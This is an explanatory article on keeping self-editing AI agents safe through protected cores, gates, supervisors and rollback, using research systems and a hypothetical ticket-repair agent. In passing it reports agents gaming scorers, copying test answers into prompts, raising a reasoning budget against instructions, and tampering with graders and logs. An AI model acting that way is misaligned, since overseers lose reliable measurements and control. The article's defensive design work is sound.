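# Rollback and supervisors for AI agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

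## Self-editing agents and the parts of a safe update system

A self-editing agent is an AI program that can change its own code, prompts and tools, and then uses the changed version for its next task. Research on such agents grew quickly in 2026, but the engineering problem is much older. Phones, telephone exchanges and flight controllers also replace or restart parts of their own software, and over some fifty years engineers have worked out how to survive a bad replacement. They protect a small part of the system from changes, test a new version before it takes over, monitor it while it runs, and return to the old version if the new one fails. These methods mostly assume that somebody other than the program wrote the update, so it is unclear how well they work when the program wrote it.

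### The model and its scaffolding

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. An agent adds software that supplies these abilities by running the model in a loop. The software gives the model a text containing instructions, the task and what has happened so far. The model requests an action, such as running a test, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the next text. This repeats until the model reports that the task is done or the software stops the loop. Commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex work this way, as Raschka explains in *Components of A Coding Agent*.

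An agent's scaffolding, which many researchers call its "harness", is everything in the agent except the language model. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, divide it into five parts. Tools are operations the model can call, such as a file search. Context is the text the software assembles for a single call to the model. Memory is whatever the agent keeps beyond that text and may look up later. Skills are packaged instructions for particular kinds of task, sometimes with scripts attached. The fifth part is the code that calls the model, runs the tools and determines when to stop.

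Scaffolding strongly influences how an agent behaves. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, review evaluations that ran the same model inside different production scaffoldings. The typical failure, such as stopping before testing the work or repeating a command that had already failed, varied more with the scaffolding's design than with the model family. The amount of text processed per solved task could differ tenfold. Scaffolding that suits one model can also hurt another, and new models arrive faster than engineers can tune scaffolding for them by hand. This is the main reason for letting agents adapt their own scaffolding.

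### How an agent edits itself

A self-edit is a change an agent makes to its own scaffolding that later runs will use. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose steps are easy to follow.

1. The agent works through a fixed set of tasks. The system records every message and tool call, together with the verdict of an automatic checker.
2. The system groups the failed runs by cause. Two runs may both have timed out, one because the agent kept repeating a failing command and the other because it never stopped exploring, and these need different repairs.
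3. The same language model, running in its current scaffolding, reads the grouped failures along with records of what already works and of earlier attempts at repair. It drafts several small changes, each aimed at one cause.
4. The system applies each draft to a copy of the scaffolding and runs the copy on the tasks. Each copy is a version, one complete state of the scaffolding that the system can store and run again.
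5. The system merges the drafts that pass into the next version, and the following round starts from there.

The resulting edits are modest. MiniMax M2.5, one of three models Zhang and colleagues tried, tended to get stuck in long runs of tool calls. The original scaffolding had a control for such cases, but it was switched off. The model's edit switched it on, set a limit of 50 tool messages, and added an instruction to stop repeating the failed path, summarise the evidence so far and take the smallest remaining step. Together with two edits to the written instructions, this raised the share of terminal tasks the agent passed from 42.2% to 53.9%.

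Across three models and three sets of tasks, the gains ranged from 3.5 to 40.6 percentage points. The largest was for GLM-5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands across everyday applications, where the pass rate rose from 44.4% to 85.0% with no change to the model itself. The same tasks were also used to select which edits to keep, so the figures probably overstate the gains somewhat. Even so, an increase of forty points leaves little doubt that a model can improve its own scaffolding.

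Zhou and colleagues write the agent at round $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (M_t, H_t)$, where $M_t$ is the model and $H_t$ the scaffolding. One round of improvement is a procedure that turns $A_t$ into $A_{t+1}$, and a self-edit changes only $H$. The difficulty is that part of the improvement procedure, such as the instructions for reading failures or drafting repairs, may itself be in $H$. An edit can then change how every later edit is made, whereas a phone update does not change the engineers who will write the next one.

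### When the edit happens, and what it leaves alone

Self-Harness edits offline, between tasks, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of past versions. Other agents edit online, during a task. Live-SWE-agent, for example, starts with only a command line and writes new tools while it solves a problem, according to the survey of earlier systems in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026). Zhou and colleagues add a mixed type, in which the agent builds its resources offline and keeps revising them as it uses them.

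There are good practical reasons to edit online. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that lets an agent replace most of its scaffolding during a task, cites a study of working agents in which 75% of the teams interviewed had no benchmark to evaluate against. Testing a candidate version offline also takes days if the task itself lasts days. But offline editing is much easier to make safe, because the system can run old and new versions on the same tasks, each in a fresh environment, before any real work depends on the result. An online edit takes effect amid half-finished work, with files already changed and messages perhaps already sent, and there may be no second copy of the situation for comparing the two versions.

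Retraining alters a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading the new numbers. A scaffolding edit changes a handful of lines that an engineer can inspect. Both kinds of change are reversible in the narrow sense that anyone who kept the old files can restore them. But scaffolding edits take little time or compute, which is partly why an agent can make one every night or every hour. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, expects AI self-improvement in the near term to begin with the scaffolding rather than with models that rewrite their own weights. Most experiments with self-editing agents hold the weights fixed.

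### A ticket-repair agent

A hypothetical firm sells booking software and receives about forty tickets a day, each a customer's report of a fault. During the day, an agent works through the tickets. For each one, it finds and changes the faulty code, runs the tests, submits the repair and emails the customer. Each night it reads the day's records and edits its own tools.

The firm's engineers wrote version 1. It has a page of instructions, four tools (search the code, edit a file, run the tests, send an email) and a notes file, which the agent reads at the start of each ticket and may add to at the end. On the first night, the agent sees from the records that it spends many steps finding the file that a failing test refers to. It creates version 2 by adding a tool that fetches the test and the file together, and this version works well.

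The engineers keep a copy of every version's code. A separate program monitors the agent. If the current version stops running, the program can start an older one using a short script that takes a version number and launches that version. The script happens to be in the same folder as the agent's tools, and all versions share one notes file.

### Four engineering ancestors

Updating a self-editing agent safely requires a checkpoint, a gate, a supervisor and a means of rollback. A checkpoint is a stored copy of the code, memory and working files from which the system can be restored. A gate is a check that a self-edit must pass before it takes effect. A supervisor is a separate process that monitors the running agent and can stop, restart or replace it. Rollback means stopping the current version and restoring an earlier one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives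 a similar list for self-modifying agents: held-out evaluation, regression testing, version isolation and rollback. All of these have a long history in ordinary engineering.

**Recovery blocks.** Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978, first published in 1975) addresses mistakes in software design as well as hardware malfunctions. In a recovery block, the program saves its state, runs its main routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs an alternate routine, which a programmer has deliberately written differently because a copy would contain the same mistake. The scheme thus includes a checkpoint, a test and rollback. Randell's test judges a result after the routine has run, whereas a gate for self-edits tests a whole version before it is given any real work. In both cases, a fault that the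 test misses gets through.

**Erlang supervisors.** Erlang is a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges. *Supervisor Behaviour*, a chapter of its official documentation, describes a process that starts, stops and monitors other processes, and restarts them when they fail. The supervisor limits how often it restarts them, in the chapter's example to one restart in five seconds. If the process fails again within that time, the supervisor shuts down everything beneath it and then itself, and the next supervisor up handles the problem. Restarting helps with temporary faults such as a lost connection, but not with a bug that recurs on every run, because the supervisor starts the same program again. A self-editing agent's supervisor must therefore also be able to start an older version.

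**Simplex.** *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, mid-1990s) presented the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade critical systems while they run. A simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one that nobody can fully verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks whether the list is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow method with a proof of correctness sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever the fast program contains.

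A flight controller has no such complete check, since it may be impossible to tell whether a given command is right. Simplex uses a weaker check, rejecting any command that might carry the aircraft out of the region in which the simple controller can keep it stable. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the limits of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha states that this arrangement works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the software that connects the two. For a self-editing agent, the corresponding part is the protected core, which the agent cannot write to and which decides which version runs. But the agent has no equivalent of the stability region, because nobody has a formula for how far a ticket-repair agent can go wrong and still be recoverable.

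**Two-partition updates.** Many Android phones carry two copies of the operating system's partitions, called slots. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes how the phone runs from one slot while the update software writes the new system to the other, checks it, and sets the phone to start from that slot next. If the new system fails to start after several attempts, the bootloader (the small program that starts the phone) goes back to the old slot. The phone also verifies the new system early in start-up, before other services can make changes that would make it unsafe to go back. The old slot holds the last known good version, which is the latest one that passed its checks and ran without a detected fault.

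A slot marked "good" can still have serious faults, though. A phone marks its current slot as successful once it can install another update, even if the screen interface keeps crashing, because the maker can then send a repair. Makers deal with the remaining faults by releasing updates gradually. They send the update to perhaps one phone in a hundred, compare crash reports with those from the rest, and widen the release if they find no problems. A firm with a single agent can do something similar by giving the new version a few tickets and leaving the rest to the old one.

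### When rollback repairs a fault

Rollback repairs a fault only under three conditions:

1. Something detects the fault.
2. The system has stored the state that the fault damaged.
3. Whoever restores that state does not depend on the faulty part.

Ordinary software usually meets the conditions for safe rollback. When a phone update fails to start, the bootloader detects the failure and switches back to the old system, which is intact in the other slot, without relying on the new one. But an update that converts a database to a new format can leave the old version unable to read its own data. Experienced engineers plan for this before release, which they can do because they wrote the update and know what it touches.

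The ticket-repair agent sometimes meets the conditions. Suppose version 3 contains a typing error in the file-editing tool and crashes on its first ticket. The watching program detects the crash and the start script launches the stored code of version 2, so the firm loses only a few minutes.

Version 4 shortens the output of the test tool to its last twenty lines to save money. The agent handles most tickets as before. In some, the line that explains the error is now missing, so the agent guesses at a repair, sees the tests pass and closes the ticket. Because nothing crashes, the fault would show only in a count of the tickets customers reopen, and finding it might take weeks. (Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar case, in which a new output filter trims the error trace that another new check needs to read.) In the meantime, version 4 has passed its checks and run without a detected fault,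 so it becomes the last known good version.

Version 5 adds a false rule to the notes file, that reports of slow searches are duplicates of a ticket the agent has already solved. By noon the agent has closed eleven tickets and emailed eleven customers, one of whom complains. The engineers restore version 4, but they had saved only the code, so version 4 reads the rule in the shared notes file and follows it. Saving the notes with the code would have prevented this, but it would not have recalled the emails, which are external effects (things the agent did outside its own system).

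That night the agent tidies its folder and makes a mistake while rewriting the start script. In the morning version 6 will not launch, and neither will versions 5 or 4, because the program watching the agent uses the same script to start all of them. The fault is obvious and every version is saved, but the system cannot recover without a person. Krentsel and colleagues use the term "fate-sharing" for the general problem that a single bad edit can disable both the agent and the logic for repairing it when they are one program.

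An agent that writes its own successor may repeat a failed update after a rollback, a problem with no close parallel on a phone. When version 3 failed, the system went back to version 2, which had written version 3. If version 2 has the same records the following night, it may well write the same edit again. A human programmer would remember the failure, but the agent can take it into account only if the record survives the rollback. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a self-edit can erase records of failed revisions, along with anything else that is unprotected.

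Besides making chance mistakes, an agent may tamper with its graders, logs and memory, a problem that Shah and Kathrotia count among the five recurring failures of self-improving scaffolding. If the agent can edit a detector, the detector may stop working, and then the first and third conditions both fail. Weng compares the whole arrangement to a program with permission to edit its own operating system, and concludes that permission controls and security have to be outside the self-improvement loop, whereas the ticket-repair firm's start script was inside it.

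## Deciding what the agent may edit

Before the ticket-repair agent's first night of editing, its engineers have to decide which files it may write to. The agent cannot improve the files they protect, so the engineers must get those right by hand, but an overnight edit may break any file it can write to. Designers of self-editing systems have made different choices about what to protect, though most prevent the agent from changing how new versions are evaluated.

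### What belongs in the protected core

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that looks for solutions to problems with checkable answers and rewrites its own scaffolding. Ganesan lets the agent edit whatever it might legitimately want to change, except anything that would let it alter its own grade. The gate, the scorers and the test data therefore go in the core, which the agent can't edit. Credentials, spending limits and the stop command have little to do with grades, but they belong there too, because protecting them limits the damage a bad edit can do.

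The gate needs the most protection, because one bad edit to it can let through every bad edit that follows. The scorers, which are the programs that turn a run into a number, are nearly as sensitive. An agent can weaken these parts without intending harm. If it has learned to save time, it may shorten a slow test suite for the same reason it shortens a slow search.

Hidden test data must be unreadable as well as unwritable. An agent that has seen the answers can copy them into its prompts, and its score then measures only the copying. *What 1k Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*, an undated post by a developer, shows an edit in which the agent wrote one task's date ranges into its prompt code. The Infinity Machine shows its agents only a public score and keeps a private set of test cases out of every environment they work in. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping graders,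 test suites and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's commands run.

The execution history is the record of the agent's actions and their results. The agent learns from this record, so it should be able to read it. Every run adds entries, but no edit should be able to change or delete existing ones. The core has to write the record itself. Ganesan's system logs tool calls directly and never relies on an agent's report of what it ran.

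Credentials are the passwords and keys that open other systems. The ticket-repair agent has to send email, but it does not need the mail server's password, because the core can hold the password and send each message at the agent's request. If a tool reads the password directly, one careless edit can copy it into the notes file for every later version to find. Shah and Kathrotia add a rule about permissions in general: a new version may never have wider access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. If $P(v_n)$ is the set of permissions of version $n$, the rule is

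$$P(v_{n+1}) \subseteq P(v_n)$$

and it follows that no version ever has more access than version 1. The rule has an awkward side, which is that an agent that gives up a permission by mistake cannot take it back. A person has to restore it, or the system has to return to an older version.

Spending limits belong in the core because an agent in a loop can spend money all night. The Infinity Machine checks a cap, by default $4 per run, before every call to the model. The choice of model and its settings affects both the cost and the evidence about whether an edit helped. If an edit moves the agent to a stronger model, the score rises and nobody can tell whether the scaffolding improved. The developer who found the copied dates also found that the agent had raised its model's reasoning budget (roughly, how much the model may think before answering) despite clear instructions not to. That is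 a single anecdote, but it illustrates why the core should enforce important limits instead of leaving them to the prompt.

The stop command must work even when the agent's own code fails. An agent that checks for a stop message only between steps will never read it if it gets stuck inside a step, so the command has to end the agent's process from outside.

Engineers can protect all of these and still leave part of the core unprotected, because the core includes everything it needs to run. The ticket-repair firm left its start script open to edits, and the same can happen with shared libraries, configuration files and the folder permissions themselves.

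Protected code can still contain bugs. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines and branches in the code that deals with the language model. The agent might find and repair faults in code it can edit, but faults in the protected core remain until an engineer notices them. This is a good reason to keep the core small enough for a person to read in full.

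### Exo: a small core with a proof

Krentsel and colleagues take this argument nearly to its limit. In Exo, their system for editing scaffolding in the middle of a task, the agent can replace the executor, the program that assembles the model's context, calls the model, and decides when and how to make further edits. The protected part stores the history and controls which executor runs.

They describe the whole system at step $t$ as a state with three parts:

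$$s_t = (d_t, e_t, \pi_t)$$

The first part, $d_t$, is the stored data, including the history and every saved version of the agent's files. The second, $e_t$, is the environment the agent acts in, such as its sandbox. The third, $\pi_t$, is the active version of the executor. A protected mechanism, $K$, carries out every operation on the protected state, and it follows two rules.

One rule makes the history append-only. If $h_t$ is the list of events up to step $t$, then $h_{t+1}$ must begin with exactly that list and may only add to its end. Earlier versions of saved files likewise stay as they were. The other rule governs replacement. The agent may propose any new executor $\pi'$, but $K$ installs it only if a separate check, the guardian $G$, accepts it:

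$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi' \ \text{ only if } \ G(s_t, \pi') = 1$$

If the guardian rejects the proposal, the current executor carries on. The guardian is Exo's gate.

Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that these protections survive any sequence of edits. The proof assumes that the stored data obeys the first rule at the start, that every operation on the protected state goes through $K$, and that every operation $K$ permits leaves the existing history intact. The history therefore stays intact after any number of operations. Installing a new executor is also an operation of $K$, so the result holds regardless of what the new executor contains or how the agent came to write it.

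A similar argument applies to the executors. Let $C$ be any property that an executor is guaranteed to have if the guardian accepts it. If the first executor has $C$, then every later one has $C$ when it is installed, because each step either keeps the current executor or installs one that the guardian has accepted.

The proof is short and assumes nothing about the agent, so its conclusion holds even if whoever writes an edit is careless or confused. Two of the ticket-repair firm's accidents would have gone differently under these rules. The agent could not have damaged the start script, because the script would have been in the core. After version 3 failed, the restored version 2 could have read about the failure in the history, because a rollback in Exo adds an entry to the history and deletes nothing.

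The proof's assumptions are hard to satisfy. If the agent can open the storage directly, or if an administrator's command can delete from it without restriction, some writes bypass $K$ and the proof no longer applies. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that their own development configuration leaves storage broadly writable and does not enforce the rules. A firm that ran Exo with those settings would not have the proof's guarantee.

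The guarantee about new versions is also only as strong as $C$. Exo's default guardian checks that the new code builds, meaning that it can be turned into a runnable program. This check would stop version 3 if its typing error prevented the build, but not if the error appeared only when the tool ran. It would also accept version 4, which trimmed the test output. $C$ is known to hold only at installation, and a version that worked then can fail an hour later because a program it calls has changed.

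A hung agent, one that has stopped making progress without crashing, breaks neither rule. The history remains intact, but no tickets get done. The proof establishes a safety property (nothing bad happens to the protected state) but no liveness property (something good eventually happens). A supervisor therefore needs the authority to stop the hung version and start another. Exo's protection of credentials is partial too. It keeps them out of the sandbox's files, but they may still reach the model's context, depending on what the core lets the agent read and which tools the agent uses.

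### What free editing gains

Krentsel and colleagues measured the benefit of this freedom by comparing Exo with an agent that started with the same scaffolding but couldn't edit it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands, both agents learned from 50 tasks and then attempted 100 new variants of them. Both passed 96.9% of the new tasks, but Exo spent $0.141 per task and the other agent $0.359. Including the cost of learning, Exo spent $32.70 in total, compared with $57.36 for the other agent. On SREGym, where agents diagnose faults in running services, the median time to a diagnosis was 53 seconds for Exo and 81 seconds for the other agent.

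Some of the AppWorld saving came from a new tool that fetched several pieces of documentation in one call, and some from a change to how the agent assembled its context. The agent moved a constantly changing task list out of its standing prompt, so more of the text stayed the same between calls. Model providers charge less for repeated text, and the repeated share rose from 57.5% to 86.1%. The agent could not have made this second change if it had been allowed to add tools but not to edit the code that assembles context.

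The benefit depends on the work and on the model. In an online role-playing game, Exo trained a character's combat skills to the maximum for $3.71, about half of what two ordinary coding agents spent, though each agent made only one such run. On quests, which seldom repeat, Exo spent more than either. With GPT-5 mini, a weaker model, it made few edits on AppWorld and never reused the tools it had built. Ticket repair is repetitive, so the firm's agent would probably benefit. But these experiments measure cost and correctness, not whether the core would withstand a damaging edit, so confidence in the core has to rest on the proof and on whether a particular installation meets the proof's assumptions.

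### A larger core: the Infinity Machine

The Infinity Machine has a larger core, which Ganesan calls the kernel. It contains the scorers and private test cases, the gate, the archive of past versions, the budget controls and the program that keeps long jobs running. The editable part, or "genome", contains prompts, tools, packaged skills and a playbook of lessons in which every entry cites the runs that support it. It also contains the instructions for the meta agent, which studies recent failures and proposes edits. Like Exo, the Infinity Machine can therefore change how it makes future edits.

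A mechanical check first confirms that each proposal changes only genome files, at most twelve of them, and leaves every kernel file byte-for-byte identical to the original. The kernel then tests the candidate on graded tasks and accepts or rejects it based on performance and cost. The byte comparison is a useful addition to Exo's approach. Exo's proof depends on the assumption that no write bypasses the core, and the comparison would expose a candidate that had altered a core file.

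The twelve-file limit makes it more likely that a person can read and understand an edit. *RRSI* (Lee et al., 2026) provides some evidence that such limits need not hurt performance. Its system restricts how many edits a candidate may bundle and screens out edits that suit only one benchmark. The system gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks it practised on and up to 4.7 points on unfamiliar benchmarks. The resulting scaffolding also processed 30% less text than scaffolding evolved without the restrictions.

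Ganesan openly describes the drawbacks of the larger core. For each attempt at a problem, the kernel picks a named strategy, such as "aggressive rewrite", and favours those that have worked before. Because the list of strategies was in the kernel, no agent could add to it. Ganesan wrote new strategies by hand three times, and considers hand-made changes to the scaffolding decisive for several of the system's results. The system tried only once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and that playbook failed the gate on cost. By Ganesan's own rule, only the record of which strategies had worked needed protection. The strategies themselves could probably have gone in the genome, since an agent might well want a new one and adding it would not change any grade.

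A scorer in the core can also simply be wrong. Four times, agents exploited a lenient scorer that they had no power to edit.

### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how much it helps to let an agent rewrite its own method of improvement. They start from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed, hand-written routine turns past results into instructions for what the coding agent should improve. A hyperagent combines the agent that does the tasks and the meta agent that makes the edits in a single Python program, and the meta agent may rewrite any of it, including itself. In the main experiments, the meta agent cannot change the language model, the evaluation or the rule for choosing which stored version to edit next. The system evaluates each new version and adds it to an archive without a gate in the usual sense, but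 a poor score makes a version less likely to become the parent of others.

In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, it wrote the reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers ran the full system and a variant whose meta agent never changed.

| Improvement procedure | Paper decisions (median test score) | Robot rewards (median test score) |
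|---|---|---|
| None (the starting agent) | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed in its original form | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Fixed, but tailored to each task by engineers | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Editable by the agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zero scores exaggerate the contrast, because the starting agent failed on papers by giving its answers in the wrong format. The difference between the tailored procedure and the editable one was not statistically significant. Engineers had designed the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed routine for coding. On the full coding benchmark, that older system scored 0.307 and the hyperagents scored 0.267, but the older system also started from a better agent.

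An editable improvement procedure seems mostly to replace tailoring that engineers would otherwise do, which is valuable when the work varies. Meta agents that had developed on papers and robots later produced good graders of olympiad mathematics, which the original meta agent had failed to do in fifty attempts. The ticket-repair firm does only coding, so it would probably lose little by protecting the nightly editing instructions.

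Protecting them would also avoid a problem of measurement. An edit to a tool affects the next task, but an edit to the meta agent affects only the quality of later versions. To measure that quality, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues hold a meta agent fixed and let it generate $k$ new versions from a starting agent $A$. They pick the version $A^*$ that does best on validation tasks and compare test scores $S$:

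$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^*) - S(A)$$

The paper uses $k = 50$. A gate would have to generate and evaluate fifty versions to get equally good evidence about a single edit to the meta agent, and few firms could afford to do that every night.

### ext: policies that a verifier can prove safe

*Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) describes ext, a system that gives the agent much less to edit. The agent writes policies for its own execution, and a verifier must prove that each policy satisfies specified rules before ext loads it. One such policy concerns compaction, which means replacing a long conversation with a summary before it exceeds the model's context limit. Commercial coding agents compact at a preset threshold, but the agent may be able to choose a better time, for instance by waiting when it is halfway through a repair and still needs the full error log.

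Wang and Akella had Claude Opus 5.5 build a Mastodon-like social network server with a context limit of 100,000 tokens. They compared ordinary Claude Code, which ends a session when the context refills immediately after compaction three times in a row, with a version that used ext for compaction. Whether the build finished depended on when compaction happened. They ran each setup only once, so the result shows that compaction policy can matter, but not how often.

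The idea comes from eBPF, which lets users run their own programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without changing the kernel's code. A fault there could bring down the whole machine, so a verifier analyses every program before it loads, as *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains. It rejects programs that could read memory out of bounds or loop without limit, and those too complex to check. A program that passes cannot crash or hang the kernel. Exo's default guardian offers no such guarantee, because code that builds without errors may still run for ever.

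This assurance is possible only because eBPF restricts what programmers can write. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program in a general language, whether it will eventually stop. A verifier that always reaches a decision and never approves a bad program must therefore reject some good ones. Huang (2026), in *Research Update*, confirms that eBPF's verifier rejects some valid programs, and adds that checks made before loading are poorly suited to properties that depend on the actual run, such as execution limits.

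A proof also covers only the rules that somebody has written down. Sen and Chakraborty (2025) argue that eBPF's verifier is necessary but cannot establish that a program complies with an organisation's policies. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a system that uses eBPF to enforce rules on what agents do, and it gives some idea of how much a rule language can express. By design, ActPlane targets only 45% of the policies in its developers' collection, and its developers consider other tools better for rules about the content of files. Within that range, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that otherwise occurred on 361 safety tasks and added between 1.9% and 8.4% overhead. ActPlane's rules constrain an agent's actions and are not a language for self-edits, so the 45% is only a rough guide to what a system like ext would leave out.

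### Choosing between a small core and a restricted language

| System | What the agent may edit | What stays fixed | What a new version must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exo | The executor and its tools | History, stored versions, guardian | By default, the code must build |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, playbook, the meta agent's instructions | Scorers, private tests, gate, archive, budget | A file check, then graded tasks and a cost limit |
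| Hyperagents | The whole agent program, including the meta agent | Model, evaluation, choice of parent | No gate, but low scorers are less likely to become parents |
| ext | Policies for its own execution | The verifier and its rules | A proof that the policy satisfies the rules |

Free editing behind a small core allows improvements that nobody planned. Exo's reorganised prompt is a good example, because a policy language would have allowed it only if the designer had foreseen that an agent might want to move its task list. The model would also have to learn the new language. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki prefer shipping code to inventing special-purpose languages, "to reduce contextual barriers", in *shirudo*, a talk on using agents to write emergency patches for Linux. Their patches are still eBPF programs, so a team can have a verifier without a new language. An operator also signs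 each patch before any machine runs it.

Restricting what the agent may edit makes most sense where an edit could do harm without lowering any score. Shah and Kathrotia report that a few corrupted training tasks can lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks in its later work. Such a rule builds without errors, so Exo's default guardian would accept it. A verifier could reject it if one of the verifier's own rules required the security checks to stay on.

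The two approaches are compatible because Exo's proof leaves the property $C$ open. With the default guardian, $C$ means that the code builds. If a verifier like ext's served as the guardian, $C$ would mean that the code satisfies the specified rules, and the induction would work as before. The agent could then submit only code that the verifier can analyse. That restriction would be too severe for the whole scaffolding but reasonable for the policies that control the agent's loop, such as when to compact, how often to retry and when to give up, because these policies are short and their failures are easy to state as rules. Tools and prompts are too varied for such rules, so it is better to let the agent edit them freely behind a gate.

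Neither approach would have stopped version 4 of the ticket-repair agent. Its code for trimming test output builds without errors, stays within its permitted files and permissions, and always terminates. A verifier would reject it only if an engineer had already required the trimmed output to keep the line explaining an error. Otherwise, the fault appears only when the new version works on tickets.

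## Testing an edit before it takes effect

The ticket-repair firm could have caught the fault in version 4 by testing it on old tickets before giving it new ones. The firm knows how the old tickets were repaired, so it can judge whether the agent's repairs are good. But an agent needs hours and a fair amount of money to work through a hundred old tickets, and many faults show up in checks that take seconds. A sensible gate therefore runs the quick checks first and stops at the first failure.

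### Five kinds of gate

| Gate | What the firm would run | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code builds | Build and load the new version (seconds) | Code that cannot run at all | Every fault in code that runs |
| Unit and smoke tests | Each tool on a fixed input, then a short trial run (minutes) | A broken tool or start script | Bad decisions by a working agent |
| Benchmark score | A hundred old tickets, with the old and new versions (hours) | A large general loss | Small losses, and harm that gains elsewhere cancel out |
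| Replay | The tickets that prompted the edit, and some the agent already handles well | An edit that fails to fix its own problem, or spoils something that worked | Harm outside the replayed tickets |
| Hidden tasks | Tickets the agent has never learned from | Edits that suit only the familiar tickets | Losses too small for the number of tickets |

A unit test checks one piece of code by itself, and a smoke test runs the whole program briefly to see whether it works. A smoke test would have stopped version 3, whose file-editing tool crashed on first use. It would also have stopped version 6, but only if the gate used the same start script as the real system. Version 4 would probably have passed both tests, because its test tool did what the agent had written it to do. A unit test could have caught the fault only if an engineer had thought to include a long error message. Catching version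 5's false rule about slow searches would have required replaying an old ticket about a slow search.

The later gates need more preparation. To rerun a ticket, the firm needs a saved copy of the booking software from the day the ticket arrived and a way to judge the repair. It also needs a stand-in for the mail server, or the test will email customers.

### Improvement with only the cheap checks

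Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tested how far an agent can improve when it has to pass only the two gates that take the least compute. Their system, ELITE, never runs a candidate version on a coding task. In each round, the model reads the agent's code and drafts seven improvements, each to address a limitation it found there. It builds each improvement in a separate copy of the current version. Scripts discard copies that do not compile or load, or that lack a required function. The model then reads the remaining copies, chooses changes that would work well together, and rewrites them as one new version. That version must also pass a smoke test of its tool calls and main loop.

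The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which, unlike ELITE, evaluate candidates on tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version partly by how well its descendants perform. All three systems started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
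| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The two Gödel machines had chosen between versions using the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software projects, so their scores there are somewhat inflated. ELITE did better on the other two benchmarks, which no system had been tuned on. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes another search without task evaluation. Records of earlier editing sessions guide the search, and its agents also improved on three benchmarks.

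ELITE needed the lightweight checks to achieve its result. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. A broken version of the agent can also make the next edit, and it tends to make bad ones.

Even with these checks, two of the five new versions that ELITE accepted in one ten-round run scored worse than the version before. Among the seven copies that preceded the first accepted version, six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks and one solved 3.3%. A temporary drop does little harm in a research run, where only the final version matters. But the ticket-repair firm uses each night's version the next morning, so a drop at any step would affect its work.

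### A benchmark gate with a cost limit

The Infinity Machine, the research agent with the large protected core, has a gate with definite numbers. It runs the old and new versions on three tasks that the agent may learn from (writing a file parser, planning a short route and colouring a graph) and two that are held out (merging intervals and packing bins). Each score lies between 0 and 1. If $S$ is the average score on a group of tasks and $C$ the cost of running them all, the gate accepts an edit only if

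$$S_{\text{new}} \ge S_{\text{old}} - 0.03 \ \text{ for both groups, and } \ C_{\text{new}} \le 1.5\, C_{\text{old}}$$

If an edit raises the score by more than 0.3, the gate holds it for a person to examine. A gain that large may be real, or the edit may have exploited a weakness in the scorer. The model must also predict which tasks its edit will fix, and the core compares the prediction with the results. If a meta agent's predictions are repeatedly wrong, the system uses that agent less often.

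Ganesan reports only one edit that the system derived from its own experience and put through this gate. The edit added four lessons from earlier research runs to the agent's playbook, such as checking which approaches previous notes had already tried. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the three practice tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the held-out tasks. But the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, a factor of 2.02, and the gate rejected the edit. The test took 57 minutes and cost $8.22.

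The cost limit worked as intended here, but the scores were poor evidence of whether the edit helped or hurt. The old version already had full marks on the held-out tasks, so the new version could not score higher. The gate also ran each task only once. If the agent fails one of three tasks outright through bad luck, the average falls by about 0.33, eleven times the permitted drop of 0.03.

### How often luck decides the result

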